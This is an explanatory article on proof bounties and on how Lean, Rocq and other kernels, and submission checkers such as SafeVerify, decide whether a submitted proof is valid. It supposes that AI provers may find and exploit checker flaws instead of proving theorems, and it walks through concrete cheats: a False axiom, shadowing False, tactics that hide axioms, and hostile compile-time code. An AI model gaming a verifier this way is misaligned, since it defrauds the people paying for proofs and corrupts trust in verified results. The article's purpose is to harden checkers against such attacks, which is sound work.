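# Proof bounties: paying people and AI systems for machine-checked theorems and verified software

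## What a proof bounty is

A proof bounty is money that someone offers for a proof of a stated theorem and pays once a computer program has accepted the proof. The theorem can be a statement in pure mathematics or a claim that a piece of software does what it should. The poster, who offers the money, writes the theorem in a language that a machine can process. The prover, who may be a person or an AI system, writes a proof in the same language, so the program can check it and no referee has to read it.

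Ordinary mathematical proofs would not allow this, because mathematicians skip routine steps and rely on their readers to supply them. *Formal Proof* (Thomas Hales, 2008) defines a formal proof as one that includes every step, traces each inference back to the axioms of mathematics, and never relies on intuition. All but trivial proofs then have so many steps that people leave the checking to a computer. They write and check these proofs in programs called proof assistants. The two most important for bounties are Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025).

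### One bounty from start to finish

In November 2024 Fomin (2024), in *blockchain theorem bounties*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, announced a marketplace for theorems and put up a few easy bounties so that people could try it. One was for the fact that reversing a list twice returns the same list. In the format that the marketplace soon adopted, the poster's file would look like this:

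```
theorem reverse_twice {α : Type} (l : List α) :
    l.reverse.reverse = l := sorry
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It means that for any type `α` (numbers, words, anything else) and any list `l` of items of that type, reversing `l` twice gives `l` again. The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts a file that contains `sorry` but prints a warning, so people can write down a theorem before they prove it. In a bounty, `sorry` marks where the prover has to supply the proof.

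The formal statement also includes every definition that those two lines use. If someone had defined `reverse` to return a list unchanged, the two lines would read the same, and the theorem would be true but worthless. Hales makes the same point about the Jordan curve theorem, saying that a complete specification lists all definitions, down to the primitives.

On paper, the prover would argue by induction on the length of the list. An empty list reversed twice is still empty. In a non-empty list, the first reversal moves the first item to the end, and the second moves it back to the front. By induction, the rest of the list also returns to its original order. In Lean, the prover can replace `sorry` with `by simp`, which tells Lean to simplify both sides using facts from the library. This works because the library already contains the theorem, which is also why nobody would pay real money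 for a proof. A serious bounty is for something the library lacks, and the proof may run to thousands of lines.

Lean expands the instruction into a complete proof term, which spells out every step, and passes it to the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that does the final check. The kernel applies the same test whether the term came from a brilliant idea, a blind search or a language model's four-hundredth attempt. Its size matters because people have to trust its code, and they can inspect a short program thoroughly. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) puts the kernel of another proof assistant, HOL Light, at a few hundred lines.

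The kernel's approval is not enough for a payout. Lean lets any file declare new axioms, which are statements the system accepts without proof. One participant in Fomin's thread imagined a submission containing an axiom named `unlimitedMoney` that asserts `False`, a statement that has no proof as long as the system is consistent. Every other statement follows from a proof of `False`, so the submitter could "prove" the theorem about lists and everything else on the marketplace. The program that checked submissions therefore allowed only Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, one governs the construction that merges equivalent objects into one, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice. The program also had to confirm that the submission proved the posted theorem and contained no placeholders.

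Kim Morrison, another participant, asked Fomin to post a bounty on `False` itself, so that people would start reporting flaws in the checker. Geoffrey Irving asked whether every bounty was already a bounty for `False`, since anyone who proved `False` could collect them all.

The money moved through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that holds funds and pays them out by fixed rules. The poster deposited the reward in the contract. The prover sent a proof to the contract, which passed it to a server outside the blockchain. The server ran Lean and reported the result to the contract, which paid if the proof passed. On the day of the announcement, Bolton Bailey proved that if P implies Q and Q implies R then P implies R, and received 0.2 ether in play money from a test network. In January 2026 Fomin was still holding back a version with real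 money because of a lack of confidence in the checker.

A bounty does not need a blockchain. *Mathematics as a service* (2020), an essay on what a market for mathematics might look like, mentions two simpler ways to make a poster's promise to pay credible. A website can hold the money from the start and refuse refunds, as Stack Exchange does with the points its users offer for answers, or it can verify identities so that a poster who doesn't pay loses their reputation.

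### Hard to find, cheap to check

The scheme is appealing because a machine can check a formal proof without referees, whose work can take years, as it did for the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74 percent. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculations. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that twelve referees worked on it for years and then gave up, exhausted. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission. Out of frustration, Hales started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof that would need no referees.

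A large international group finished it in 2014, after writing about half a million lines of proof script. This took an estimated 20 work-years, or about 36,000 hours of skilled labour at 1,800 hours a year. A laptop can recheck the main part in about five hours. The proof also depends on nearly a thousand inequalities, which took about 5,000 processor-hours to verify on rented machines. But processor-hours are cheap and anyone can buy them, and the team finished this part in under a week by running 32 cores in parallel.

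Because a machine checks the proof, the person who posts a bounty doesn't need to know who or what produced it, or be able to follow it. Once a project has fixed its definitions and the statements of its lemmas (the smaller theorems on the way to the main one), a formal proof of any lemma helps, "no matter where, how, or by whom it is produced", as Hales puts it.

In *Is there a bounty system?*, Khoriaty (2024) asked the Lean forum whether customers could "buy" proofs without having to understand them. His examples were a Lean version of a published paper, an optimal solution to a problem in someone's software, and a lemma that a busy mathematician would rather delegate. A market like this stalls early with ordinary prose proofs because, as *Mathematics as a service* points out, somebody would have to decide what counts as a complete proof, which one came first and whose it was. A proof checker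 makes the first of those decisions, and a timestamp helps with the second.

The idea of proof bounties also came from a complaint that formalizing a known result does too little for anyone's career. *Blow-up factor*, a 2018 message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, made this complaint and argued that people who care about formalization should pay for it, as software companies pay outsiders who find bugs.

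### Why not just hire someone?

The people who answered Khoriaty were mostly sceptical, for practical reasons. Mathematicians already have ways to pay for work. Johan Commelin pointed to grants, which typically cover a doctoral student or a postdoctoral researcher for one to three years, and to companies that fund doctoral projects at universities by contract. Commelin acknowledged that grants are not very fine-grained, and a lemma that would take a specialist two days is far too small for one. Andrew Yang replied that people on the forum already hand lemmas to each other without payment as part of normal collaboration.

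Mac Malone gave the fullest case for bounties. They are fast, because paying only for the first valid proof gives provers a reason to hurry. The poster does not have to vet provers, which matters to a small firm that cannot tell a competent proof engineer from a fraud. Bounties are also open to posters who know nobody in the field and do not want to negotiate a contract. Malone compared them to Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, which helps far more people than private tutors could.

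Kyle Miller objected that bounties leave the uncertainty with the people who do the work. If several provers take up the same theorem, the first to finish gets the whole bounty and the others get nothing. Miller noted that publishers who need illustrations for a book hire an illustrator instead of paying only the first to finish. The objection is strong, and Malone conceded that the speed benefits only the buyer. If four equally able provers each spend a week on a $1,000 bounty, each can expect $250, and the poster gets one proof from four weeks of labour. Provers who anticipate this will avoid theorems that seem likely to attract many others, or will want a much larger bounty.

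Bailey answered that, for the same price and specification, a bounty differs from a contract only in that the buyer doesn't have to find a particular person. To deal with the race, Bailey suggested auctioning the exclusive right to claim a bounty for a limited period. That would protect the prover's time, but a poster who sells exclusivity to the wrong bidder loses months, which is part of what bounties were meant to avoid.

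Two other objections concern the person posting the bounty. Jireh Loreaux doubted that posters will always be satisfied with a proof that the proof assistant accepts. They may have good or bad reasons for refusing to pay, so he concluded that a market would need arbiters. Mario Carneiro, who wrote the proof checker Metamath Zero, warned in Fomin's thread that money changes the kind of answer people send in. Volunteers answer most questions on the Lean forum and gain nothing from a trick. When a question carries a bounty, people first consider how to get around the rules, so the poster may get a worse answer than by simply asking. That is a good reason not to put bounties on questions that a friendly expert would answer quickly for free. It matters less for a theorem that needs months of work, because few volunteers have that much time to give.

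### From Erdős's cheques to AI provers

People offered cash for proofs before proof assistants existed. The mathematician Paul Erdős put small bounties on hundreds of open problems, and solvers had claimed only a handful in the twenty years before Nautilus described them in *Cash for Math* (2017). People judged the results. When a new proof came very close to settling a $500 problem, Ronald Graham, who paid out the prizes after Erdős's death, wanted to reward it somehow even though it did not fully solve the problem, Quanta Magazine (2017) reported. Flyspeck seems to have been the first project to combine payment with machine checking. Brown, Kaliszyk and colleagues (2022) write in *Proofgold* that it involved "to some extent a centralized bounty system", but they give neither sums nor rules, and Hales's own retrospective credits travel between Munich, Pittsburgh and Hanoi with sustaining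 the collaboration. A short-lived market for Coq proofs opened around 2013 and paid in bitcoin. Brown, Kunčar and Urban then cited the labour Flyspeck took when they proposed a decentralized "proof market" in *Formal Verification of Smart Contracts*, where the first author of a valid proof would collect the reward without dealing with the poster. Proofgold, a blockchain with its own proof checker, has run such bounties since 2020, and provers had resolved 2,836 of its 13,142 by April 2025, according to *Exploring Formal Math on the Blockchain* (Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2025). The newest entrants are AI systems that write formal proofs.

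AI systems have made proof bounties, once a niche idea, a practical matter. The chronology on the *About* page of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists nine Erdős problems that a Google DeepMind system had proved autonomously by May 2026. A formal proof refuting Erdős's conjecture on unit distances followed in July. It was written with human guidance and runs to 1.2 million lines, more than twice the length of Flyspeck. In September Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had carried the highest bounty on Proofgold in April 2025. Long formal proofs used to require a team of specialists and years of funding, but AI systems now write them far more cheaply. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a wager about Lean's reliability, mentions tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in venture capital flowing into formal methods.

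AI systems give the poster of a bounty many more possible provers. They also produce submissions that nobody will ever read, and because they can try thousands of variations at little cost, they may find a flaw in the checker as easily as a proof. Whether the poster gets anything for the money then depends on the answers to three questions.

The kernel and the program around it must correctly check whether a proof is valid, even when people can earn money by getting an invalid one accepted.

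The formal statement in a bounty may not match what its poster meant. Bailey once posted a bounty on Fomin's marketplace for a proof that π is transcendental, meaning that π is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The formal statement left out "nonzero", which made it false, because the polynomial that equals zero everywhere also equals zero at π. No prover could collect the reward, and Bailey had no way to get the deposit back.

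Even with a bounty, a valid proof of the right theorem may never arrive if the reward is too small for the risk, or if the people best placed to find the proof expect someone else to find it first.

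## How a proof checker decides that a proof is valid

Lean and Rocq check a proof much as a compiler checks a program for type errors. In a typed programming language, every expression has a type, such as "number" or "list of words", and the compiler rejects a program that passes a word to a function that takes numbers. In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (an expression) of that type. The statement `False` is a type with no terms, so it has no proof.

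Anyone who has proved that P implies Q can turn a proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of the implication is therefore a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q, and both systems write the implication as the type of such a function, P → Q. A proof of "for every number n, n + 0 = n" is also a function, which takes a number and returns a proof of the equation for that number.

Checking a proof then means checking a type. Rocq's manual describes the kernel as a type checker that "verifies that terms have their expected types". Lean's kernel does this in two steps, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers. It computes the type of the term the prover supplied, which shows what the term proves, and then tests whether that type equals the statement to be proved.

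### One proof, step by step

The theorem that won Bolton Bailey play money on the first day of Fomin's marketplace is short enough to follow all the way through. If P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) (f : P → Q) (g : Q → R) : P → R :=
  fun p => g (f p)
```

`Prop` is the type of all statements, and `f` and `g` are names for the two assumed implications. The second line is the proof, a function that takes a proof `p` of P, applies `f` to get a proof of Q, and applies `g` to the result.

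The kernel needs two rules here. If `h` has type A → B and `a` has type A, then `h a` has type B. And if an expression has type B whenever `x` has type A, then the function that takes `x` to that expression has type A → B. It works from the inside out:

1. `p` has type P, because it is the argument of a function that takes proofs of P.
2. `f` has type P → Q and `p` has type P, so `f p` has type Q.
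3. `g` has type Q → R and `f p` has type Q, so `g (f p)` has type R.
4. The whole function takes a proof of P to a proof of R, so it has type P → R.
5. The statement is also P → R, so the kernel accepts the proof.

(Strictly, P, Q, R, `f` and `g` are arguments of the function too, and the kernel treats them just as it treats `p`.)

If a prover leaves out `f` and submits `fun p => g p`, the kernel rejects the term because `g` takes a proof of Q and `p` is a proof of P. P and Q could be any two statements, so the kernel can't treat them as equal. The kernel also rejects `fun p => f p`. Every step in that term is correct, but it proves P → Q, so the final comparison with P → R fails.

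### The script needs no trust

Nobody wants to write a term of several thousand lines by hand. Most people write a script of tactics, which are small programs that build the term piece by piece:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) (f : P → Q) (g : Q → R) : P → R := by
  intro p
  apply g
  apply f
  exact p
```

`intro p` assumes a proof of P, named `p`, and leaves R as the goal. `apply g` reduces the goal from R to Q, `apply f` reduces it from Q to P, and `exact p` finishes the proof. Lean builds the same term as before and passes it to the kernel. A Rocq script for this theorem uses the same four tactics and ends with `Qed`, which triggers the kernel's check.

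A tactic can be complicated or buggy without producing a false theorem, because the kernel rejects any bad term the tactic builds. The user only loses some time. People call this separation between tactics and the kernel the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician who pioneered proof checking by computer. Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters, with two exceptions. Tidy proofs about software are more useful because programmers have to adapt them whenever the software changes, and a sufficiently complicated proof can use vast amounts of the checker's memory.

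Lean's elaborator translates both the theorem statement and the proof from what people type into the kernel's language. If it mistranslated the statement, the kernel would check a proof of the wrong theorem. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* considers it extremely unlikely that a mistranslated statement would still type-check and be provable in the way the user expected. This is less reassuring for bounties, where a stranger can earn money from any mismatch, than for someone proving their own theorem, so bounties need a separate submission checker to compare statements.

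### What makes a kernel grow

Two rules for functions are enough for `chain` but not for most of mathematics, which needs numbers, lists, recursion and ways to calculate. Supporting these in the kernel takes a lot more code.

**Inductive types.** A user defines a new kind of object by listing the ways to build one. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel generates a recursor from this declaration, which is used for both induction and recursion. Given a result for zero and a way to get from the result for n to the result for n + 1, the recursor produces a result for every natural number.

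The kernel has to refuse some declarations, such as this one:

```
inductive Bad
  | mk (f : Bad → False) : Bad
```

The only way to build a `Bad` is to give its constructor, `mk`, a function from `Bad` to `False`. Any `b` of type `Bad` therefore contains such a function, and applying it to `b` itself proves `False`. This argument works for every `b`, so it is a function from `Bad` to `False`. `mk` turns that function into a `Bad`, and applying the function to this new object proves `False` with no assumptions. To prevent this, the kernel rejects any declaration in which a constructor takes a function whose input is the type being defined.

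Nested types take more work to check. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives the example of an expression that is either a single character or an array of further expressions. Lean defines arrays in terms of lists, so the kernel temporarily replaces the declaration with three ordinary ones (expressions, lists of expressions and arrays of expressions), checks those, and translates them back. A missing check in this procedure let the kernel accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026.

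**Termination.** Suppose someone defines a function `f` from numbers to proofs of `False` by f(n) = f(n + 1). The types match, since each side is a proof of `False`, but the function never returns. If the kernel accepted it, `f 0` would count as a proof of `False`. Rocq's kernel therefore checks that each recursive call works on a smaller part of the original input. Lean's kernel has no such check. According to Lean's reference manual, the elaborator first rewrites every recursive function using recursors, which always terminate. Where the recursion does not follow the structure of the data, as in Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, the term has to include a proof that some quantity decreases with each call. Rewriting functions before they reach the kernel keeps the termination checker out of the trusted code, but functions that need such a proof often run more slowly in the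 kernel.

**Universe levels.** Types are terms too, so they need types. The number 3 has type `Nat`, and `Nat` has type `Type`. If `Type` had type `Type`, a user could derive a contradiction similar to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. So `Type` has type `Type 1`, which has type `Type 2`, and so on. The kernel calculates and enforces these levels. For example, a data type that can store any member of `Type` must itself belong to `Type 1` or higher. Many theorems leave the level as a variable so that they apply at every level, which means the kernel must compare formulas such as max(u, v + 1). One method is to check the comparison in two cases, first with a variable equal to zero and then with it equal to one more than another level.

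**Definitional equality.** Two types can be the same without looking the same. This theorem, a variation on one in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, depends on that:

```
def double (k : Nat) : Nat := k + k
theorem double_three : double 3 = 6 := rfl
```

The term `rfl` proves that anything equals itself, but `double 3` and `6` are different expressions. The kernel unfolds the definition of `double`, gets 3 + 3, and computes that this is 6, which matches the other side. To do this, it needs an evaluator for Lean's language. Counting successors one at a time would be impractical for large numbers, so the kernel also has built-in arithmetic, and users have to trust the library that performs it.

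Lean's equality test can accept that a equals b and that b equals c but fail to establish that a equals c. People can also construct inputs on which the checker never stops. According to the reference manual, neither property affects soundness, but someone who runs a bounty still needs a time limit, since a hostile submission could make the checker run forever.

The size of the code reflects all this. HOL Light's kernel has about 500 lines in a single file, while Lean's official kernel fills a directory of C++ files, as a commenter on Hacker News pointed out. Nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent Lean checker in Rust, has under 5,000 lines, which one careful person can still read, though it would take more than an afternoon.

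### Listing the axioms

The kernel does not judge whether an axiom is true. If the axiom is a well-formed statement, the kernel lets it in. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, shows how an axiom that asserts `False` leads to a proof that 2 = 5. The `unlimitedMoney` axiom from Fomin's thread works the same way:

```
axiom unlimitedMoney : False
theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := False.elim unlimitedMoney
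```

Lean accepts both lines. To find out what a theorem rests on, the user types `#print axioms one_eq_two`, and Lean replies that it depends on `unlimitedMoney`. The command follows the whole chain of lemmas, so an axiom buried in a distant one still appears. For an ordinary theorem the answer is often this:

```
depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These are the three standard axioms that Fomin's checker allowed. `propext` concerns equivalent statements, `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice, and `Quot.sound` is used to merge objects, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. A theorem that still contains `sorry` has `sorryAx` in its list of axioms. Each use of `native_decide`, which runs compiled code to settle a question, adds another axiom to the list, because the proof then depends on the whole compiler being right.

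The equivalent in Rocq is `Print Assumptions chain`. For our example it prints "Closed under the global context", which means the proof uses no axioms. It also lists any lemma whose proof ends with `Admitted`. Rocq users who want classical logic import it from the library as an axiom, so the poster of a Rocq bounty has to decide which axioms to allow.

Posters should be wary of allowing more axioms, because one that looks harmless can be inconsistent with the rest. In some programming languages, a function that works on lists of any type cannot look at the items, so applying it before or after converting every item gives the same result. The *Axioms* chapter turns this property into an axiom and derives `False` from it. Lean's classical logic allows a function that empties a list of numbers but leaves every other list unchanged. If a list contains one non-number and the conversion turns every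 item into 42, converting first gives an empty list, while converting last gives a list containing 42.

The three standard axioms are much safer to trust. Werner and Carneiro established that Lean's theory is consistent exactly if ordinary set theory is consistent with the assumption that infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sets too large for the usual axioms to construct. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves more precisely that a statement of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of them, has a proof in Lean exactly if it has one in that extended set theory. Few mathematicians would worry about a bounty that allowed only these three axioms, though the kernel's code could still implement the theory incorrectly.

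### Other ways to build a checker

HOL Light and its relatives do not need proof terms. They follow the LCF approach, named after a proof assistant from 1970s Edinburgh. Robin Milner's team created the programming language ML for it, with a protected type, `thm`, for theorems. Only the kernel's functions, one for each rule of inference, can produce a value of this type. To prove `chain`, a user would call functions to assume P, combine P with P → Q to get Q, combine Q with Q → R to get R, and discharge the assumption to get P → R. Each call returns a theorem, and the system can then discard the steps that produced it. Stored proofs "tended to clog up the working space", according to the preface to the Edinburgh system, quoted by Paulson (2012) in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*.

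This design allows a 500-line kernel, but users also have to trust the programming language to protect `thm`. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, considerably reduces that concern by proving that HOL Light's rules of inference are sound and that an implementation of its kernel in CakeML, a dialect of ML, follows them.

Metamath keeps the whole proof but makes the checking as simple as possible. A proof is a list of references to axioms and earlier theorems. For each one, the checker substitutes expressions for the variables and confirms that the result matches, symbol by symbol. The checker has no built-in recursion, which users define within set theory. It also has no evaluator, so a calculation that Lean's kernel does by itself has to appear in the proof line by line. Metamath Zero, Mario Carneiro's successor to Metamath, keeps the statements in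 one file for people to read and the proofs in another for the machine. This suits a bounty because the poster can write the first file and the prover the second.

Dafny, and Verus for Rust programs, rely on an automatic solver instead of a small kernel. The programmer writes code along with the conditions it should satisfy, and the tool translates both into logical formulas for the solver, usually Z3. If the solver reports that the conditions always hold, the tool accepts the program without separately checking the solver's reasoning. Users therefore have to trust both the translation and the solver, which is a large and heavily optimized program. In slides shown in June 2026, the Lean FRO complained that Dafny "has a vast TCB" (trusted computing base). The Lean FRO is a competitor, but its description is fair.

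These solvers save a lot of work when they succeed, but when they fail it can be hard to tell why. Langley describes solver runs in F*, a language of the same kind, that go on for hours with no sign of whether they will finish, and experienced users who write all their code to suit what the solver can handle. The Lean FRO's slides mention that small edits to a program used to break Z3's proofs. In a bounty this could lead to disputes, since a submission that passes on the prover's machine might time out on the poster's. Lean now has a tactic called `grind` that uses techniques from such solvers but produces a proof term for the kernel to check. Producing checkable proofs need not make a tool slower. In preliminary results, Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier inside Lean, was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

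### How much belongs in the kernel?

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. Five days later Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, argued in the essay *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that design choices in Lean and Rocq had led to such problems. He objects both to storing proof objects and to building so many features into the kernel.

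Bertrand Russell remarked that postulating what one wants has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". A kernel with built-in inductive types and recursion postulates them, while Isabelle and the HOL systems derive them from a few axioms. For example, one can define the even numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. Set theory already guarantees that this set exists. To define a recursive function, one shows that each recursive call works on something smaller, then proves by induction that exactly one function satisfies the equations. Isabelle's code for these derivations sits outside the kernel, so a mistake in it leads to a failed proof, not a false theorem.

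Paulson admits that the work is like breaking rocks. On his page *Papers on (Co)Induction and (Co)Recursion*, he calls it "surprisingly difficult" to derive recursion from basic principles and says that support for it has only recently become good enough. He also says he is not sure why dependent type theories, the family that includes Lean's and Rocq's, cannot do the same. But Isabelle now has these derivations, so its users do not have to repeat them.

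Paulson compares proof objects to a spare car that one tows everywhere in case the first breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. When Lean's kernel failed, independent checking also failed.

Defenders of Lean and Rocq on Hacker News replied that these systems need to calculate. HOL Light's kernel can do little more than substitute an argument into a function, so any other calculation takes a chain of inferences. The kernels of Lean and Rocq can run whole programs. This allows proof by reflection, in which the prover writes a program that decides some kind of question, proves once that the program is correct, and then has the kernel run it. The proof term stays short even if the calculation is long. This is an advantage but not a decisive one, since the Flyspeck project did its long calculations in HOL Light.

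The defenders also want a proof that something exists to show how to compute it. Another commenter doubted that anyone really extracts programs from proofs, since it is easier to write the program as an ordinary definition and export that, which Isabelle can also do. The defenders' argument is even weaker for Lean, because Lean's standard axioms can stop the kernel from evaluating an expression to a number. The textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* calls the choice principle "entirely antithetical to a computational interpretation".

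The better argument for proof objects is that a different program can check them. Two days after Paulson's essay, Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, published his account of the bug, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). He reported that an OpenAI model specialized in cybersecurity had since found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from false theorems in circulation, so they don't contradict Paulson's claim about the past, but they do suggest that a second checker usually catches what the first one misses. De Moura also rejected a proposal to restrict the programs that users can run inside Lean. An attacker could get around such limits, so the kernel has to reject bad terms on its own, in its own process, and proof terms make that possible.

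Someone who posts a bounty can send a finished proof term to a second checker on another machine without running any of the prover's code there. This advantage doesn't justify a large kernel, because Metamath also stores complete proofs and has one of the simplest checkers. One can therefore accept Paulson's complaint about built-in features and still want proof objects.

Lean's developers have since moved some way towards his view. In October 2026, de Moura reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Arthur Adjedj was simplifying the official kernel and working on even simpler ones. The same release of Lean included another kernel, con-leche. Under Joachim Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent, assuming that the underlying set theory is consistent. Such a proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel however long its code is, so there is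 much less reason to keep kernels tiny. It does not cover the compiler that turns the kernel into a running program, and people still have to read the specification to check that the proof is about the right rules.

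## Checking that a submission proves the posted statement

Yoichi Hirai created Proof Market, the short-lived website that paid bitcoin for Coq proofs, and later described it in a set of slides, *Blockchains* (Hirai, 2017). Anyone could post a theorem, with or without a bounty. A prover uploaded a proof and a bitcoin address, and could ask for a price on top of the bounty. If the proof passed, the prover got the bounty, but the site kept the proof secret until somebody paid any extra price the prover had asked for.

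To prevent cheating, the site rejected submissions that contained certain words. They included "Load", "Declare" and "external", which occur in Coq commands that bring in outside code. Hirai also offered 0.999 bitcoin for a proof of `False`. On 3 January 2014 someone collected it with these lines:

```
Inductive False := I.

Theorem inhabitant : False.
Proof.
exact I.
Qed.
```

The first line defines a new type called `False` with one member, `I`. Coq's library already has a type called `False`, which has no members, but the new definition hides it for the rest of the file. `I` is a member of the new type, so the kernel correctly accepted the proof, but the market wrongly treated a theorem about the submitter's `False` as one about the library's. A longer list of banned words would not have helped, since `Inductive` is the standard way to define data types in Coq and serious proofs often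 need new ones. Hirai announced the payout on the site with the words "Well deserved" and posted a new bounty on `False`.

The winner later wrote to Hirai, still hoping to prove Coq itself inconsistent. Coq did turn out to be inconsistent ("Indeed, anything was provable in Coq", Hirai writes), and Hirai closed the site.

He does not name the bug. *critical-bugs.md*, the Coq developers' list of serious errors, never mentions Proof Market, but one entry fits the dates well. Coq's kernel identifies variables by their position, and it miscounted positions when computing what users may construct by case analysis on an inductive type. The error dated from May 2006 and affected the version that Proof Market ran. Maxime Dénès found it and fixed it in the development version on 24 January 2014. Dénès fixed a similar miscount in another part of the kernel that April, so the bug fixed in January is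 only a good guess.

### What a submission checker has to do

The kernel checks that a term has a certain type, given the definitions and axioms. In a bounty, a stranger writes the file, so another program must confirm that the type is the posted statement and that the stranger hasn't tampered with anything the kernel relies on. Fomin's first submission checker did very little of this. It put the posted theorem and the submitted proof into one file, ran Lean, and looked for an error or a `sorry`.

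A proper checker should compare the terms that Lean produces from the posted and submitted statements, along with every definition those terms depend on, directly or indirectly. Comparing the text is not enough, because the two versions of `False` look the same on the page, and a Lean file can also change what a symbol such as + means. For example, the theorem about reversing a list twice mentions `List.reverse`, which Lean's library defines with a helper function. That function works by recursion on lists, and lists are an inductive type with two constructors. If all of these match, the submitted theorem means the same as the posted one. Provers can still add any definitions and lemmas that the statement does not depend on.

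The checker must also list the axioms behind the proof and reject any that the poster has not allowed. This also catches placeholders more reliably than searching the file for the word `sorry`, since Lean sometimes inserts the placeholder itself. In April 2025 Wang Jingting noticed that some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system, were false. A bug in an old version of Lean let a command that searches for proofs fail and leave a placeholder without warning. Niels Voss included this case in a history of such incidents that he posted in the Lean forum thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025).

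A strict list of allowed axioms can exclude honest proofs. The company Harmonic's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used `native_decide`, which relies on the compiler and adds an axiom. Kim Morrison reviewed those uses by hand and found them fine. A bounty that pays automatically has no such reviewer, so its poster should ban `native_decide`, even though some provers will then have to find a slower proof.

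The list of axioms is reliable only if Lean's own records are. A Lean file can contain programs that extend Lean, such as new tactics, and these programs can access Lean's store of accepted theorems. In September 2023 Jannis Limperg used this to create a proof of `False` that `#print axioms` did not detect. Sebastian Ullrich suggested a tool that would recheck the compiled proofs with the kernel without running any of the file's tactics. Voss believes that this led to lean4checker, which works this way.

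A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it, with the full permissions of the user's account. A hostile submission could delete the poster's files or rewrite the posted theorem before the checker compares the submission with it. The checker therefore has to compile submissions in a sandbox, which restricts the files a program can read or write and the computers it can contact.

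People still try to check submissions by banning certain words. In February 2026 Austin Hatfield presented a benchmark of 297 unsolved conjectures in *zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026). It rejected proofs that contained any of 19 words, treated warnings as errors, and listed axioms. Forum members pointed out that a file could still appear to prove a theorem without doing so. Hatfield agreed that the first version did not deserve to be called "zero-trust", and planned to switch to a checker that compares definitions.

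### SafeVerify

In November 2024, a developer who goes by GasStationManager faced the same problem as Fomin while building a website for programs with proofs of correctness. Users found ways to cheat the site, and GasStationManager then wrote SafeVerify. Fomin adopted it for his marketplace about a week after his announcement.

According to the *SafeVerify* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the tool takes two compiled files. The target contains the posted theorems, with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and the submission should supply those proofs. SafeVerify first rechecks the contents of both files with Lean's kernel. For each theorem or definition in the target, it looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind and type. Definitions must also have the same body, unless the poster left a gap for the prover to fill. Finally, SafeVerify checks that the submission uses only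 Lean's three standard axioms.

This would have stopped the 2014 trick if the poster's file had included the definition of `False`. SafeVerify compares only what is in the target file, and it does not recheck imported libraries unless someone modifies it to do so. Whoever runs it has to compile the submission first, and so also has to provide the isolation.

If a poster leaves a definition for the prover to fill in, SafeVerify also lets the submission change any definition that mentions it, even a complete one. Suppose the poster leaves a sorting function unfinished and defines "correct" to mean that this function always returns a sorted list. A prover could then redefine "correct" to mean something trivial. The poster can avoid this by making the function an input to the definition of "correct", so that the definition applies to any function and doesn't mention the unfinished one.

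SafeVerify has still been useful outside Fomin's marketplace. It has verified some entries on the official leaderboard of PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition, and there are special versions for rechecking the published proofs of several AI systems.

### Was Lean the wrong choice?

Two days after Fomin announced the switch to SafeVerify, Mario Carneiro told him that the plan was risky. Fomin had chosen a blockchain to minimize trust issues, but Carneiro thought it would maximize them, because "every piece of code is its own bug bounty". Nobody seriously worries that a volunteer will slip a false axiom into the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, but people will try when money is at stake. "You have to design for security and lean is not designed for security", he wrote. He reminded Fomin of Proof Market and advised against large bounties, since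 people would drain the program's funds several times. He recommended that a checker on a blockchain use a simple system, such as HOL Light, Metamath or his own Metamath Zero.

Patrick Massot added that these were not flaws in Lean, since resisting attackers had never been one of its goals. Kim Morrison feared that people would confuse a failure of Fomin's checker with a failure of Lean. Bolton Bailey thought that enough effort could make Lean secure enough, but worried that users might believe it was secure before it was. Fomin kept using play money and invited everyone to attack the system. Voss saw some value in that, because small losses would at least show which attacks work.

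Carneiro was right about Lean in everyday use, but most of the danger comes from the part that compiles files and runs the programs in them. That part does not have to be secure if a checker can extract the finished proof and examine it elsewhere. In the thread, Voss similarly suggested a separate kernel hardened against attack, though he noted that a bounty would still need checks on axioms and statements.

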